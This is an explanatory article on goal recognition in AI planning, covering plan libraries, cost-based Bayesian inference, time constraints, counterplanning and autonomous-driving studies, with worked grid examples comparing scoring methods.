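# Goal recognition and AI safety: inferring what other agents want from what they do, in time to act

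## What is goal recognition?

Goal recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its actions. The agent, called the actor, may be a person, a robot or a piece of software. The system that watches the actor and infers its goal is called the recogniser. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying the problem in the 1970s, at first as a question about how people understand one another. Much of the recent work is in automated planning, the field that builds programs for finding courses of action.

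*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) gives an example adapted from earlier work on human-robot teams. A robot is helping Alice make breakfast. She will drink either coffee, which takes a mug and ground beans, or juice, which takes a glass and pressed oranges. She will eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. If Alice takes a mug from the cupboard without saying anything, two of the four possible breakfasts remain, and the robot can reasonably start grinding the beans. It still doesn't know which food she wants, so fetching the cereal now would be a guess.

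Before the robot can reason about the mug, it has to turn its camera's output into something like "Alice takes a mug". This step, called activity recognition, assigns a label to each stretch of a stream of sensor readings, and it is difficult mostly because the readings are noisy. Goal recognition usually starts once the labels are in place. It takes an ordered sequence of discrete observations and outputs a goal, often with a probability attached. This is difficult because a single observation can be evidence for several goals. For example, Alice might open the fridge to get the cream cheese or the milk. Plan recognition infers the goal and also a structure that shows how the observed steps fit together, which steps Alice has finished and which are still to come. The robot can help by grinding beans if it knows only her goal, but it needs her plan to stay out of her way at the kettle.

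The boundaries between these tasks depend on the level of description. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review from 2021, gives the example of someone fetching bread. Going to the bakery is an action towards getting bread, but it is also a goal, which the person reaches through actions such as leaving the house. Getting bread is in turn a step towards having lunch. The observations don't determine which level to treat as the goal, so whoever builds a recogniser has to choose. Many papers also use the term "intent recognition", which Mirsky and colleagues advise against because different readers take "intent" to mean a commitment, a mental state or the outcome a senior officer wanted.

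### The formal problem

The formal statement borrows most of its parts from planning. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment: the mug is in the cupboard, the beans are whole. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are facts it adds and facts it deletes. Grinding requires beans in the grinder; it adds "the beans are ground" and deletes "the beans are whole". In symbols, performing action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

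s′ = (s ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a).

The facts and the actions together form the model of the world, which planning researchers call the domain. A planner is a program that takes a domain, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The domain is like a road map on which each junction is a state and each road is an action, and the planner looks for a route.

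Each action also has a cost, a number that is zero or greater, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. If every action costs 1, the cost of a plan is its length. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost. Costs are useful for goal recognition because agents tend to avoid plans that cost more than necessary. For example, someone who wants coffee will probably not walk round the table before getting it.

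A goal recognition problem keeps the domain and the starting state. Where the planner had one goal, the recogniser has a list of candidate goals, and it has the observations besides. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define the task by exactly these four items and leave open what form the answer should take, since methods differ on this. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), add a fifth: a prior probability for each candidate goal, meaning how likely that goal is before the recogniser has seen anything. The answer is then a probability for each goal *G* given the observations *O*, which follows from Bayes' rule:

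P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G).

Here P(G) is the prior. The likelihood, P(O | G), is the probability of these observations if the actor is pursuing *G*, and α is the number that makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose Alice drinks coffee on four mornings out of five and juice on the rest, so the prior for coffee is 0.8. When she comes in and switches on the light, the probability of coffee stays at 0.8, because she is equally likely to do that on either kind of morning. Then she takes a mug. If she does this on nine coffee mornings in ten and, absent-mindedly, on one juice morning in ten, the probability of coffee rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. In most applications, nobody has recorded how often each action accompanies each goal, so the likelihoods have to come from another source. Ramírez and Geffner derive them from the costs of plans.

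The list of candidate goals may be incomplete, though most versions of the problem assume that it includes the actor's true goal, as Meneguzzi and Pereira note. If Alice has taken the mug to glue its handle back on, and mending is not on the list, the probabilities for coffee and juice will still add up to 1, and coffee will still be rated far more likely than juice.

### What the recogniser gets to see, and when

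Sometimes the recogniser works after the fact from the complete sequence of actions, as an investigator does with the log of a break-in. In online recognition, the observations arrive one at a time, and the recogniser revises its answer after each one while the actor is still busy. Alice's robot has to work online, because recognising that she wants coffee is no use once she has drunk it.

An early answer is more useful but more often wrong. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with a walker on an 11-by-11 grid who sets out from the middle of the bottom row towards one of six possible destinations, A to F. Up to the third step, the most probable destinations are A, B and C. After the seventh, they are C and D. E, the walker's actual destination, becomes the single most probable one only after the eleventh step. It took this long partly because the walker did not take a shortest path to E or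 to any other destination.

The recogniser may also see only part of what happens. Under full observation every action leaves a correct record, but under partial observation some actions leave none, and a sensor may also report something that did not occur. Meneguzzi and Pereira call these defects missing and noisy observations. A record with gaps can still help identify the goal if it preserves the order of the actions. In the usual formulation, a plan fits the observations if they all occur in it in the right order, with any number of other actions in between. The plan *a, b, c, d, e, a* therefore fits the observations *b, d, a* but not *b, d, c*. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) gives the example of an agent that starts in room A of a building and is heading for room C, I or K. The recogniser sees it go from A to B and, some time later, from F to G, but sees nothing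 in between. Assuming the agent takes a shortest route, the recogniser can rule out room C, because no shortest route to C includes both moves, but it cannot tell whether the agent is heading for I or K.

### Whether the actor knows, and cares

Goal recognition depends a good deal on the actor's attitude to the recogniser. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the recogniser or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the actor chooses its actions to make its purpose clear. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, traces both terms to work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen ten years earlier. Waern and Stenborg (1995), in *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition*, also list obstructed recognition, in which the actor knows about the recogniser and works against it. Other writers call this case adversarial.

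The same mug means something different in each setting. If Alice is half asleep and has forgotten the robot, taking out the mug suggests only that she is going to make coffee. If she first holds it up to the camera, she is sending the robot a message, and the robot may conclude that she wants the beans ground now. If she is keeping breakfast a surprise, she may have taken out the mug to mislead the robot, because she is actually going to press oranges.

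Waern and Stenborg argue that a cooperative actor makes the recogniser more complicated, because the recogniser must interpret how the actor expresses itself and sometimes also reason about what the actor believes the recogniser can understand. Keyhole recognition avoids both problems, and Meneguzzi and Pereira say this is why it is the most common assumption in research. They add that it leaves many of the best current algorithms open to misdirection by an actor that hides its goal.

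### Plan libraries

In *The plan recognition problem* (1978), Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson named the field and defined its task as inferring an actor's goal from a sequence of actions and organising those actions into a plan that shows which subgoals serve the goal. Researchers still quote this definition. The three presented their system, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory of how human observers understand what another person is doing. Over the following years, most work was specific to one application, such as understanding stories, taking part in a dialogue or helping a computer user. Kautz and Allen published a general theory in 1986, with cooking as the example, and Kautz later described it at length. The theory centres on the plan library, a hand-written catalogue of the activities an actor might be engaged in and the steps that make up each one.

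One of Kautz's examples shows how a recogniser uses such a library. In its four entries, going hiking consists of going to the woods, hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque consists of going to the bank. Suppose the recogniser learns that someone has got a gun. The entries alone don't imply anything about that person's goal, because people could also get guns for reasons that aren't in the library. The recogniser has to assume that the library is complete, so that every act of getting a gun belongs to one of the entries. Then it can conclude that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

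Next the person goes to the bank. This still does not prove a robbery, because a hunter might be cashing a cheque on the way to the woods. Kautz adds another assumption, that the actor is doing the fewest separate things that explain the observations. A robbery is one activity, whereas hunting and cashing a cheque are two, so the recogniser infers a robbery. If other information rules out a robbery, it infers that the person is hunting and cashing a cheque.

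The reasoning is clean, but the conclusion is surely wrong for most people who own a gun and have a bank account. Robberies are rare, and the theory cannot take that into account. Kautz saw this, and said that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the outset. Charniak and Goldman (1991) took that approach in *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition*. They used rules to build a Bayesian network, a graph of facts linked by conditional probabilities, from a store of general knowledge, and then looked for the most probable plans.

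Adding probabilities did not fix the other weakness, which is that somebody has to write the library. Kautz deliberately restricted the method to domains where all the ways of achieving a goal can be listed beforehand, and so to stereotyped behaviour, because a recogniser free to chain actions into new plans would face infinitely many of them. The restriction was sensible for small and settled domains. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, reports that library-based recognisers are very fast and accurate, but that the libraries are laborious to write and require a great deal of knowledge about the domain. Even a single goal can be reached in many ways. For example, a grid of eleven by eleven squares, with moves only along the rows and columns, has 184,756 different shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. A compact notation can shorten such a list,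 but the author of the library still has to foresee what belongs on it.

People's behaviour is also hard to predict. Waern and Stenborg watched five people read Usenet news, two of them thinking aloud, and wrote a library of the strategies they saw, including clumsy and mistaken ones. Critics of this practice had objected that people can make endlessly many kinds of mistakes, so no catalogue can include them all. Waern and Stenborg replied that a few common errors cover most of what happens in news reading, which seems fair for so narrow a task. They conceded that keyhole recognition would be very hard and perhaps impossible where new strategies turn up often. They also could not tell, as they had hoped to, whether a reader who lingered over an article was interested in it or was trying to find out whether it was interesting, because the two looked the same on the screen.

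In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner, who described plan recognition as "planning in reverse", replaced the library with a model of the available actions and a list of candidate goals. An ordinary planner, slightly modified, would produce the plans when the recogniser needed them. (Despite the titles of their papers, this early work inferred the goal rather than the plan.) Meneguzzi and Pereira date the first practical recogniser based on a model of actions to 1995, but most later work adopted the 2009 formulation. For the grid, the model is little more than four rules for moving one square, which generate all 184,756 routes and every detour. Somebody still has to write the model, and most methods assume that it is complete and correct, but writing it takes much less knowledge than writing a library. However, the recogniser has to run a planner for every candidate goal instead of looking the steps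 up.

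## Why do machines that must act in time need it?

Running a planner for every candidate goal takes time, and the actor keeps acting in the meantime. Predicting only the actor's next action would take less computation and, for many purposes, would work just as well. It works less well when two actors take the same next step for different goals and the right response depends on the goal. Suppose a driverless car is waiting to enter a roundabout while another car comes round towards it. The other driver may leave at the exit just before the entry, or may stay on and cross in front. In either case, the driver follows the curve at a moderate speed for the next second or so, and even a perfect prediction of that second would not show whether there will be a gap.

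In *ROSA*, Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the destination improves such a prediction. They trained a neural network on drone recordings of a real roundabout to predict where every road user would be over the next five seconds, and from this whether an entry would be occupied. One version of the network also received the exit each vehicle would take. This made no difference one second ahead, when 98% of the predicted occupations were real in both versions. Five seconds ahead, 56% were real without the exits and 75% with them, and the share of real occupations that the network predicted rose from 47% to 75%. On this roundabout, a machine that can respond within a second could ignore destinations, but one that needs five seconds would make many more mistakes without them. The network received the true exits, so a system that had to infer them would presumably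 gain less.

### The time condition

An inferred goal is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. Let t_obs be the time until the decisive observation, the one that first makes the goal clear enough to act on. Let t_comp be the time the recogniser then needs to compute its answer, t_resp the time the response takes, and t_harm the time until the harm happens or the opportunity passes. The condition is

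t_obs + t_comp + t_resp ≤ t_harm.

Suppose a warehouse worker is walking down an aisle. At the end she will turn left to the packing tables or right into the path of a loaded robot. She starts to turn after 4 seconds, and if she turns right, she and the robot will collide at 8 seconds. The robot needs 2.5 seconds to stop. That leaves 8 − 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 seconds to infer which way she is going. A recogniser that takes 2 seconds will be half a second too late, even if its answer is right.

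A faster computer helps only up to a point. If the worker did not start to turn until 5.6 seconds, even an instant answer would come too late, because 5.6 + 2.5 is more than 8. The robot could instead act on weaker evidence, such as a glance to the right at 3 seconds, and accept more false alarms. Or it could prepare part of the response before the goal is clear. If it slows down as soon as anyone enters the aisle, and can then stop in 1.5 seconds, the time for computing grows to 2.5 seconds. (It would also reach the crossing later, which helps further.)

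### Stopping an opponent

Counterplanning means making a plan to keep another agent from reaching its goal. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*, built a counterplanner that doesn't depend on domain-specific rules. It infers the opponent's most probable goal with Ramírez and Geffner's method, then lists that goal's landmarks, the facts that every plan for it must make true at some point. It picks the landmark the opponent would reach first among those its own side can remove before the opponent gets to them. An ordinary planner then produces the blocking plan.

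In the paper's example, a terrorist is fleeing a city through the airport, the train station or the bus terminal. The police have cameras at key points but can set up only one checkpoint. When a camera shows the fugitive at point L1, the airport becomes the most probable goal. Every route to the airport also passes through L2 and L3, and the police can reach either in time, so they set up the checkpoint at L2.

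The experiments covered parcel deliveries, the fleeing terrorist, attacks on computers, stacks of blocks and a grid with locked doors, with ten problems for each. The counterplanner saw between 10% and 70% of the opponent's plan before it responded. Seeing more of the plan usually made the inferred goal more accurate, but it also left fewer places to block the opponent. In the delivery problems, with an optimal planner, the counterplanner had the right goal in seven cases out of ten after half the plan, and it stopped the opponent in eight. It can stop an opponent whose goal it has got wrong if the true goal and the inferred one share a landmark. After 70% of the plan, it had the right goal in nine cases but stopped the opponent in only six. In the attacks on computers, however, it had the right goal every time after 10% of the plan and always stopped the attacker.

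This counterplanner stood still until it had inferred a goal. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022) made it move from the start in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*. As long as no single landmark blocks all the goals that are still likely, the new version heads for the centroid, the state with the lowest average cost to the landmarks it may have to block. Landmarks that several goals share get more weight. On one map, three squares in the middle lie on the way to both the bus and the train station, so each counts twice as much as a square at one of the stations. The patrol car moves one square towards the middle while the fugitive moves north. The fugitive's move makes the airport unlikely, and the car is now near enough to block the way. If the car had stood still for that one step, no plan would have worked. But if the fugitive had headed for the airport, moving to the middle would have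 been a mistake.

The table shows the share of problems in which each strategy stopped the opponent, out of 100 random problems per domain.

| Domain | Stands still until the goal is clear | Moves at random | Heads for a random target | Heads for the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and fugitive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rover on Mars | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
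| Hiring graduates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Even a random choice of target did better than standing still in all four domains, so part of the gain comes from setting off towards some place that might matter. Choosing the centroid did better still in three of them. Differences of 0.1 are small compared with the spread the paper reports, so the result for the blocks is the clearest.

Neither experiment counts computing time against the counterplanner. The simulated opponent takes one action per step, however long the counterplanner needs for that step, which averaged 37 to 62 seconds in the 2022 experiment. In the 2018 block problems, working out the goal with an optimal planner took between 14 and 18 minutes. The results might carry over to a fugitive who needs a minute or more to cross each square of the map, but probably not to a robot arm that moves a block every few seconds. Computing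 time is less of a problem for the attacks on computers, where recognition took a second or less. Both studies also made the task easier by using opponents that acted in full view, never changed their plans and always had a goal that was on the list.

### Judging whether there is time to wait

A recogniser can try to estimate beforehand whether the decisive observation will come in time. The one in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) works from a plan library and learns from past episodes. Each time it observes a step in a given situation, it records how long it then takes to rule out all plans but one. The average for that step and situation is the expected recognition time. It also counts how often each plan turned out to be the true one. If it has confirmed one plan 20 times and the only rival 5 times, it gives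 them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

With every new observation, the recogniser compares the expected time to identify the plan with a deadline, after which a response would no longer work. It also compares the probability of the likeliest plan with a threshold set by the designer. In the warehouse, if computing takes half a second, the deadline is 8 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 5 seconds. If the expected time to identify the worker's plan is 4 seconds, the recogniser can keep watching, though 4 seconds is only an average and it may take longer this time. If the expected time is 6 seconds and one plan is already above the threshold, it can respond to that plan without waiting for confirmation. If no plan is above the threshold, it should ask her where she is going.

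The rule is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Fagundes and colleagues tested it on simulated observations of a football-playing robot's behaviour and showed that the expected times stabilise with experience, in one case at about 21 time steps after about six episodes. They did not test whether a machine that follows the rule responds in time more often than one that doesn't.

A threshold on probability also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. If there is one chance in ten that the worker will turn right, the robot should probably slow down, even though she is much more likely to turn left. *Plan-, Goal-, and Intent- Recognition*, a research group's overview of its own work, describes an approach called utility-based plan recognition, which judges the possible activities by their impact on the observer. It is meant to catch suspicious events that other methods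 ignore as unlikely.

### When another driver's goal changes the decision

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) compares the same driving planner with and without goal recognition in simulation. With goal recognition, the system lists the places each nearby car could be heading for, works out how well the car's driving so far fits each destination, and uses the resulting probabilities to plan its own manoeuvres. In one scenario, the system has to enter a road at a junction. A car on that road slows down and waits. Waiting would make no sense if the driver were going straight on or turning left, so the driver is probably letting an oncoming car pass before turning right. The system pulls out while the car waits.

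Across 100 variations of this scenario, the system took 7.2 seconds on average. The same planner took 9.8 seconds when it assumed that other cars would hold their speed, because it did not pull out until the other car had nearly stopped. Goal recognition let the system pull out earlier, once the other car's slowing down indicated that it would turn. A version that always gave way took 12.9 seconds. At a roundabout, the corresponding times were 8.5, 10.5 and 10.9 seconds. Goal recognition made little difference in a lane-changing scenario, where every version made the same change and took about 6 seconds.

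The benefit depends on how the planner handles uncertainty about other cars' goals. Albrecht and colleagues tested a variant of their system that planned only for each car's most probable goal and route, and it was slightly faster in two of the four scenarios. They then made the other car accelerate suddenly and drive straight on. The variant had collisions in 2–3% of these runs, while the full system, which also planned for the less likely goals, had none. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) similarly reports that predicting other drivers' intentions shortened journeys, but that fewer vehicles arrived successfully when the planner ignored the uncertainty of the predictions.

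*SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) presents a method for taking connected automated cars through a junction shared with human drivers. In a stress test where 65% of the human drivers were hesitant, removing the system's estimate of the human drivers' intentions raised the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.34% and the average crossing time from 43.9 to 49.9 seconds. However, the researchers scored the estimate by whether it predicted a driver entering the junction, which is closer to predicting a next action than a destination.

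Predictions about other cars also seem to affect how trained driving models plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal prediction of the surrounding vehicles changed the model's own plan in 113 of 181 cases. These predictions were about the vehicles' movements, so the result provides little evidence about goals themselves.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

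A simple rule is enough, and easier to check than goal recognition, if one response is safe whatever the actor wants and the only drawback is delay. A driverless car, for example, might just keep its distance and wait until the way is clear. Albrecht and colleagues' results partly support this approach. In two simulated towns, the version that always gave way completed every route, as the full system did, but took longer. A simple rule can also be enough in counterplanning. If every road out of the city crosses the same bridge, the police can close the bridge without knowing where the fugitive is going.

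The roundabout studies are weaker evidence for the value of goal recognition. Knowing which exits other cars would take greatly improved Schlamp and colleagues' five-second forecasts, but it helped the car that used those forecasts much less. In scenes where the way was blocked, speed advice based on the forecasts prevented 58% of stops without the exits and 63% with them. This may be because the system makes a new forecast every second, and a car's destination adds little once the car is close. *ROSA-RL* (Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues, 2026) then left out destinations altogether. Its system forecasts whether the entry will be occupied in each of the next five seconds, and how certain this is. In scenes that would otherwise have required a stop, it reduced stops by 80% and waiting time by 90%, about as much as a system that knew the future occupancy exactly. So a machine can respond well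 to other drivers without explicitly working out where they are going, at least over five seconds and when it only has to choose its speed.

But waiting is not always safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on merging into a roundabout. The system collided in 8 of 120 runs. In 103 of the 112 runs without a collision, the assessors rated it conservative or ultra-conservative for the margin it kept before a possible collision. General caution did not prevent the 8 collisions, but the study doesn't show that inferring the other drivers' goals would have.

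The rule fails more plainly when waiting leaves too little time to respond. The police who stood still until the goal was clear stopped only three fugitives in ten. No rule about keeping a distance would have helped them, because a patrol car cannot guard the airport and the train station at once and has to set off before the fugitive is near either.

Asking an actor what it intends works better than inferring it when the actor is willing and able to answer. The connected cars in *SIGN-MAPPO* send one another their intentions, and when the researchers switched this off, the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%. The human drivers at the same junction sent no messages, so the system had to estimate what they would do. An opponent has good reason to lie. Fagundes and colleagues add that there may be no channel for the question, that an enemy may be listening, and that people may answer late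 or wrongly. In the warehouse, a robot that called out as soon as the worker entered the aisle would have up to 5.5 seconds to get an answer and process it, which is probably enough. But if it called out to everyone who walked past all day, people would soon stop answering.

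## How is a goal worked out from actions?

When nobody can ask the actor its goal, the recogniser must infer it from behaviour. The two founding methods assume that actors tend to reach their goals without wasting much effort. For each candidate goal, the recogniser predicts how an actor pursuing it would probably behave, then checks which prediction best fits the observed behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner's method compares the effort that whole plans require, while *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) calculates how likely each step is.

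A small example illustrates both. An actor starts at square (0,0) of an open grid, where the first number is squares east and the second is squares north. It can move one square north, south, east or west, and each move adds 1 to the length of its path. The three candidate goals are A at (4,0), due east; C at (0,4), due north; and B at (4,4), the far corner between them. The recogniser observes two steps east and then one step north.

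### Keeping the goals whose cheapest plans fit

In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner used a strict test. A goal stays on the list only if at least one of its cheapest plans fits the observations. Let c(G) be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *G*, and c(G, O) the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that includes the observations *O* in the right order. The goal passes if

c(G, O) = c(G).

After two steps east, the actor can still reach A in a total of 4 steps and B in 8, the minimum for each. Reaching C would now take a total of 8 steps instead of 4, which rules out C. After the step north, B still takes 8 steps, but A takes 6 instead of 4, which rules out A and leaves only B.

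An ordinary planner doesn't accept observations as input, so the recogniser has to write them into the planning problem. In Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 version, it adds one new fact for each observation. Performing the first observed action makes the first fact true, and performing each later one makes its own fact true only if the previous fact is already true. A plan that ends with the last fact true must therefore include every observed action in order. To find c(G, O), the recogniser uses the planner to find an optimal plan that reaches *G* with the last fact true.

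The same test works on problems other than finding routes. One of the 2009 examples starts with a tower of six lettered blocks, which are S, T, A, R, E and Y from top to bottom. The actor wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The recogniser observes the actor lift T off A, lift R off E and, later, pick T up from the table. All three words require the first two moves. Only "tray" passes the test, because its T goes on top, so the actor has to put T down and pick it up again later. "Year" has no T, and the T in "yeast" is at the bottom, so it can stay on the table.

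Ramírez and Geffner ran 778 problems of this kind, with about 20 possible words in each. After a tenth of the actor's moves, the test left ten words on average, and after half of them it left two. But the simulated actors always followed an optimal plan, and the test doesn't work for actors that don't. If the actor on the grid stepped back south from (2,1), no shortest path to A, B or C would include all four of its moves, so the test would rule out every goal. The same would happen with the walker described earlier, who took a roundabout route to E.

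### Turning extra cost into a probability

At the end of the 2009 paper, Ramírez and Geffner suggested a remedy, which was to weight each goal by how much extra the observations cost an actor who is pursuing it. A simple way to do this is

P(G | O) = α · exp(−β · [c(G, O) − c(G)]) · P(G).

As before, P(G) is the prior and α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β, which is greater than zero, sets how fast a goal's weight falls as its extra cost grows.

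This example uses β = 1 and equal priors. After two steps east, the extra cost is 0 for A and B and 4 for C. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for A and B and exp(−4) = 0.018 for C. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives probabilities of about 0.495 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.009 for C. After the step north, the extra costs are 2 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. The weights are then 0.135, 1 and 0.018, and the probabilities are 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016. C has become slightly more probable, although its extra cost is the same, because A has lost most of its weight.

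A smaller β makes the recogniser more cautious. With β = 0.25, the same three moves give 0.31 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.19 for C, so B is still ahead but far from certain. As β approaches zero, the probabilities approach the priors and the actor's behaviour stops mattering. With β = 3, B's probability is above 0.99, and with even larger values the formula gives almost the same results as the strict test. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, say that values above 1 penalise slight deviations, while values between 0 and 1 reflect more scepticism about the actor's rationality. This dividing line depends on the unit of cost. If each move cost 2 instead of 1, every extra cost would double, and β = 1 would give the results that β = 2 gives now. So a value of β that works in one application may be wrong for another.

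Under this scoring, the cost of the actor's path so far counts equally against every goal, so it cancels out, and only the starting square and the current square matter. If the actor steps back south to (2,0), the probabilities return to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, as if it had never gone north. Masters and Sardina proved that the ranking of the goals depends only on these two positions whenever the score is the extra cost of a path.

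### The 2010 formula

The method that most later work builds on uses a slightly different comparison. Let c(G, ¬O) be the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that does *not* fit the observations. The planner finds it when the recogniser asks for *G* with the last box unticked, which makes two planner calls for each goal. The cost difference is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O),

and the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O))).

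The formula comes from treating a plan's probability as proportional to exp(−β · its cost). The lowest-cost plan that fits the observations then has weight exp(−β · c(G, O)), and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't has weight exp(−β · c(G, ¬O)). The likelihood is the first weight divided by the sum of the two, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior.

On the grid, the cheapest path to A goes straight east and takes 4 steps. The cheapest path to A without the two observed steps east leaves the bottom row and comes back, which takes 6 steps, so Δ = 4 − 6 = −2. Many of the 8-step paths to B begin with two steps east and many don't, so Δ = 0. For C, Δ = 8 − 4 = 4. The likelihoods are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.018, which give probabilities of 0.63 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.01 for C. This seems better than a tie between A and B, because someone going to B might just as well have gone north first, so two steps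 east are stronger evidence for A. If the actor is going to B, the formula will give the wrong goal the highest probability for a while, but Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable, since A was the better predictor of the observed moves.

The extra-cost scoring in the previous section simplifies this formula in two ways. It compares c(G, O) with the lowest-cost plan of any kind, and it uses the exponential directly as the weight. Masters and Sardina proved that, for path-finding, the first simplification changes a goal's cost difference only if *every* lowest-cost path to that goal includes the observations, as happens here with A. This never happened in their randomly generated problems, which used game maps and layouts of connected rooms. The second simplification makes unlikely goals look a little less likely. After the step north, only the second changes the result. The 2010 formula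 gives 0.19, 0.78 and 0.03, while the simplified scoring gives 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016.

Unlike the strict test, the 2010 formula tolerates wasted steps. When the walker on the larger grid had taken six steps, the shortest route to destination A that included those steps had a length of about 11.2, against 8.1 for one that didn't. For C, the difference was only 0.8. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so both goals remain candidates, but C is well ahead.

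The formula is simple, but it considers only one plan that fits the observations and one that doesn't. Strictly, the likelihood should be the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that fit. Ramírez and Geffner themselves point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and one of them fits the observations, the likelihood should be about 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2. Masters and Sardina give a more extreme example, a map with 2 shortest paths to one goal and 3,003 to another. The actor is on a shortest path to both, so the formula rates the two goals equally. But an actor that picked a shortest path at random would be much more likely to be there if it were going to the first goal.

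They also object that the formula breaks down in a maze with a single path to the goal, because a plan that doesn't fit the observations then has infinite cost. This objection is weaker because it applies to how they wrote the formula in their program, which divides infinity by infinity. In the form given above, the likelihood is 1.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including block words, parcel deliveries, attacks on computers and meals in a kitchen. Given half of the actor's actions, the method with an optimal planner always rated the true goal most probable, alone or tied with others. Given only a tenth of the actions, it did so in 75% to 100% of the problems, depending on the domain. Ties were common. In the block problems, about six of the 20 words shared first place after a tenth of the actions, and about two after half.

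These are good results, but the test conditions favoured the method. The simulated actors followed optimal plans in four of the domains. They didn't in the other two, but there the recogniser had only two or three goals to choose from. The true goal was always on the list. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, and later researchers have mostly kept the framework while relaxing the assumptions. For example, *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) extended it to actions with uncertain outcomes. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) instead used goal recognition to improve planning. Its planner treats each unfinished plan like an observed actor and first explores the plans that seem most clearly directed at the goal, which improved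 some of the best existing planners.

### Judging each step

Baker and colleagues approached the problem from psychology, to explain how people infer goals. They proposed that an observer has a mental model of how someone with a given goal would plan, and uses it to work backward from the person's actions to their goal. They call this inverse planning.

Their model of the actor is a Markov decision problem. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each result of an action, and the costs. It can therefore include chance, as in golf, where a player chooses the club and the shot but not exactly where the ball lands. For each goal, the model gives a policy, meaning a rule that says how likely the actor is to take each action in each state. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper, write it as

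P(a | s, G) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

Here *s* is the current state and *a* an action. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, which is minus the total cost the actor can expect if it takes *a* now and then carries on to *G*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the recogniser computes the right-hand side for every available action and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The actor usually takes the best action but sometimes a worse one, and β again says how strongly it prefers the cheaper options. Bayes' rule then gives

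P(G | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(G) · P(a₁ | s₁, G) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, G).

On the grid, suppose β = 1 and the actor expects to follow a shortest path after its next step. (Baker and colleagues' model also allows for later mistakes, which makes the calculation longer.) If the goal is A, stepping east from (0,0) leads to a total cost of 4, and each of the other three moves leads to a total cost of 6. The probability of a step east is therefore exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + 3 · exp(−6)), or 0.71. If the goal is B, east and north are equally good, so the probability of going east is 0.44. If the goal is C, it is 0.10. Multiplying by the probabilities for the second step gives 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.006 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives the probability of each goal, which is 0.72 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C.

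The table compares the three ways of scoring the same moves, always with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Moves seen | Scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | Extra cost | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| East, east | 2010 formula | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| East, east | Step by step | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| East, east, north | Extra cost | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| East, east, north | 2010 formula | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
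| East, east, north | Step by step | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The two methods agree on the most likely goal after the third move, but the step-by-step method gives A a higher probability than extra-cost scoring does because it still counts the first two moves in A's favour. After the step back south, extra-cost scoring returns A and B to a tie. The step-by-step method puts A at 0.80, because an actor heading for A would take that step to correct a mistake, while one heading for B would have little reason to undo a useful move.

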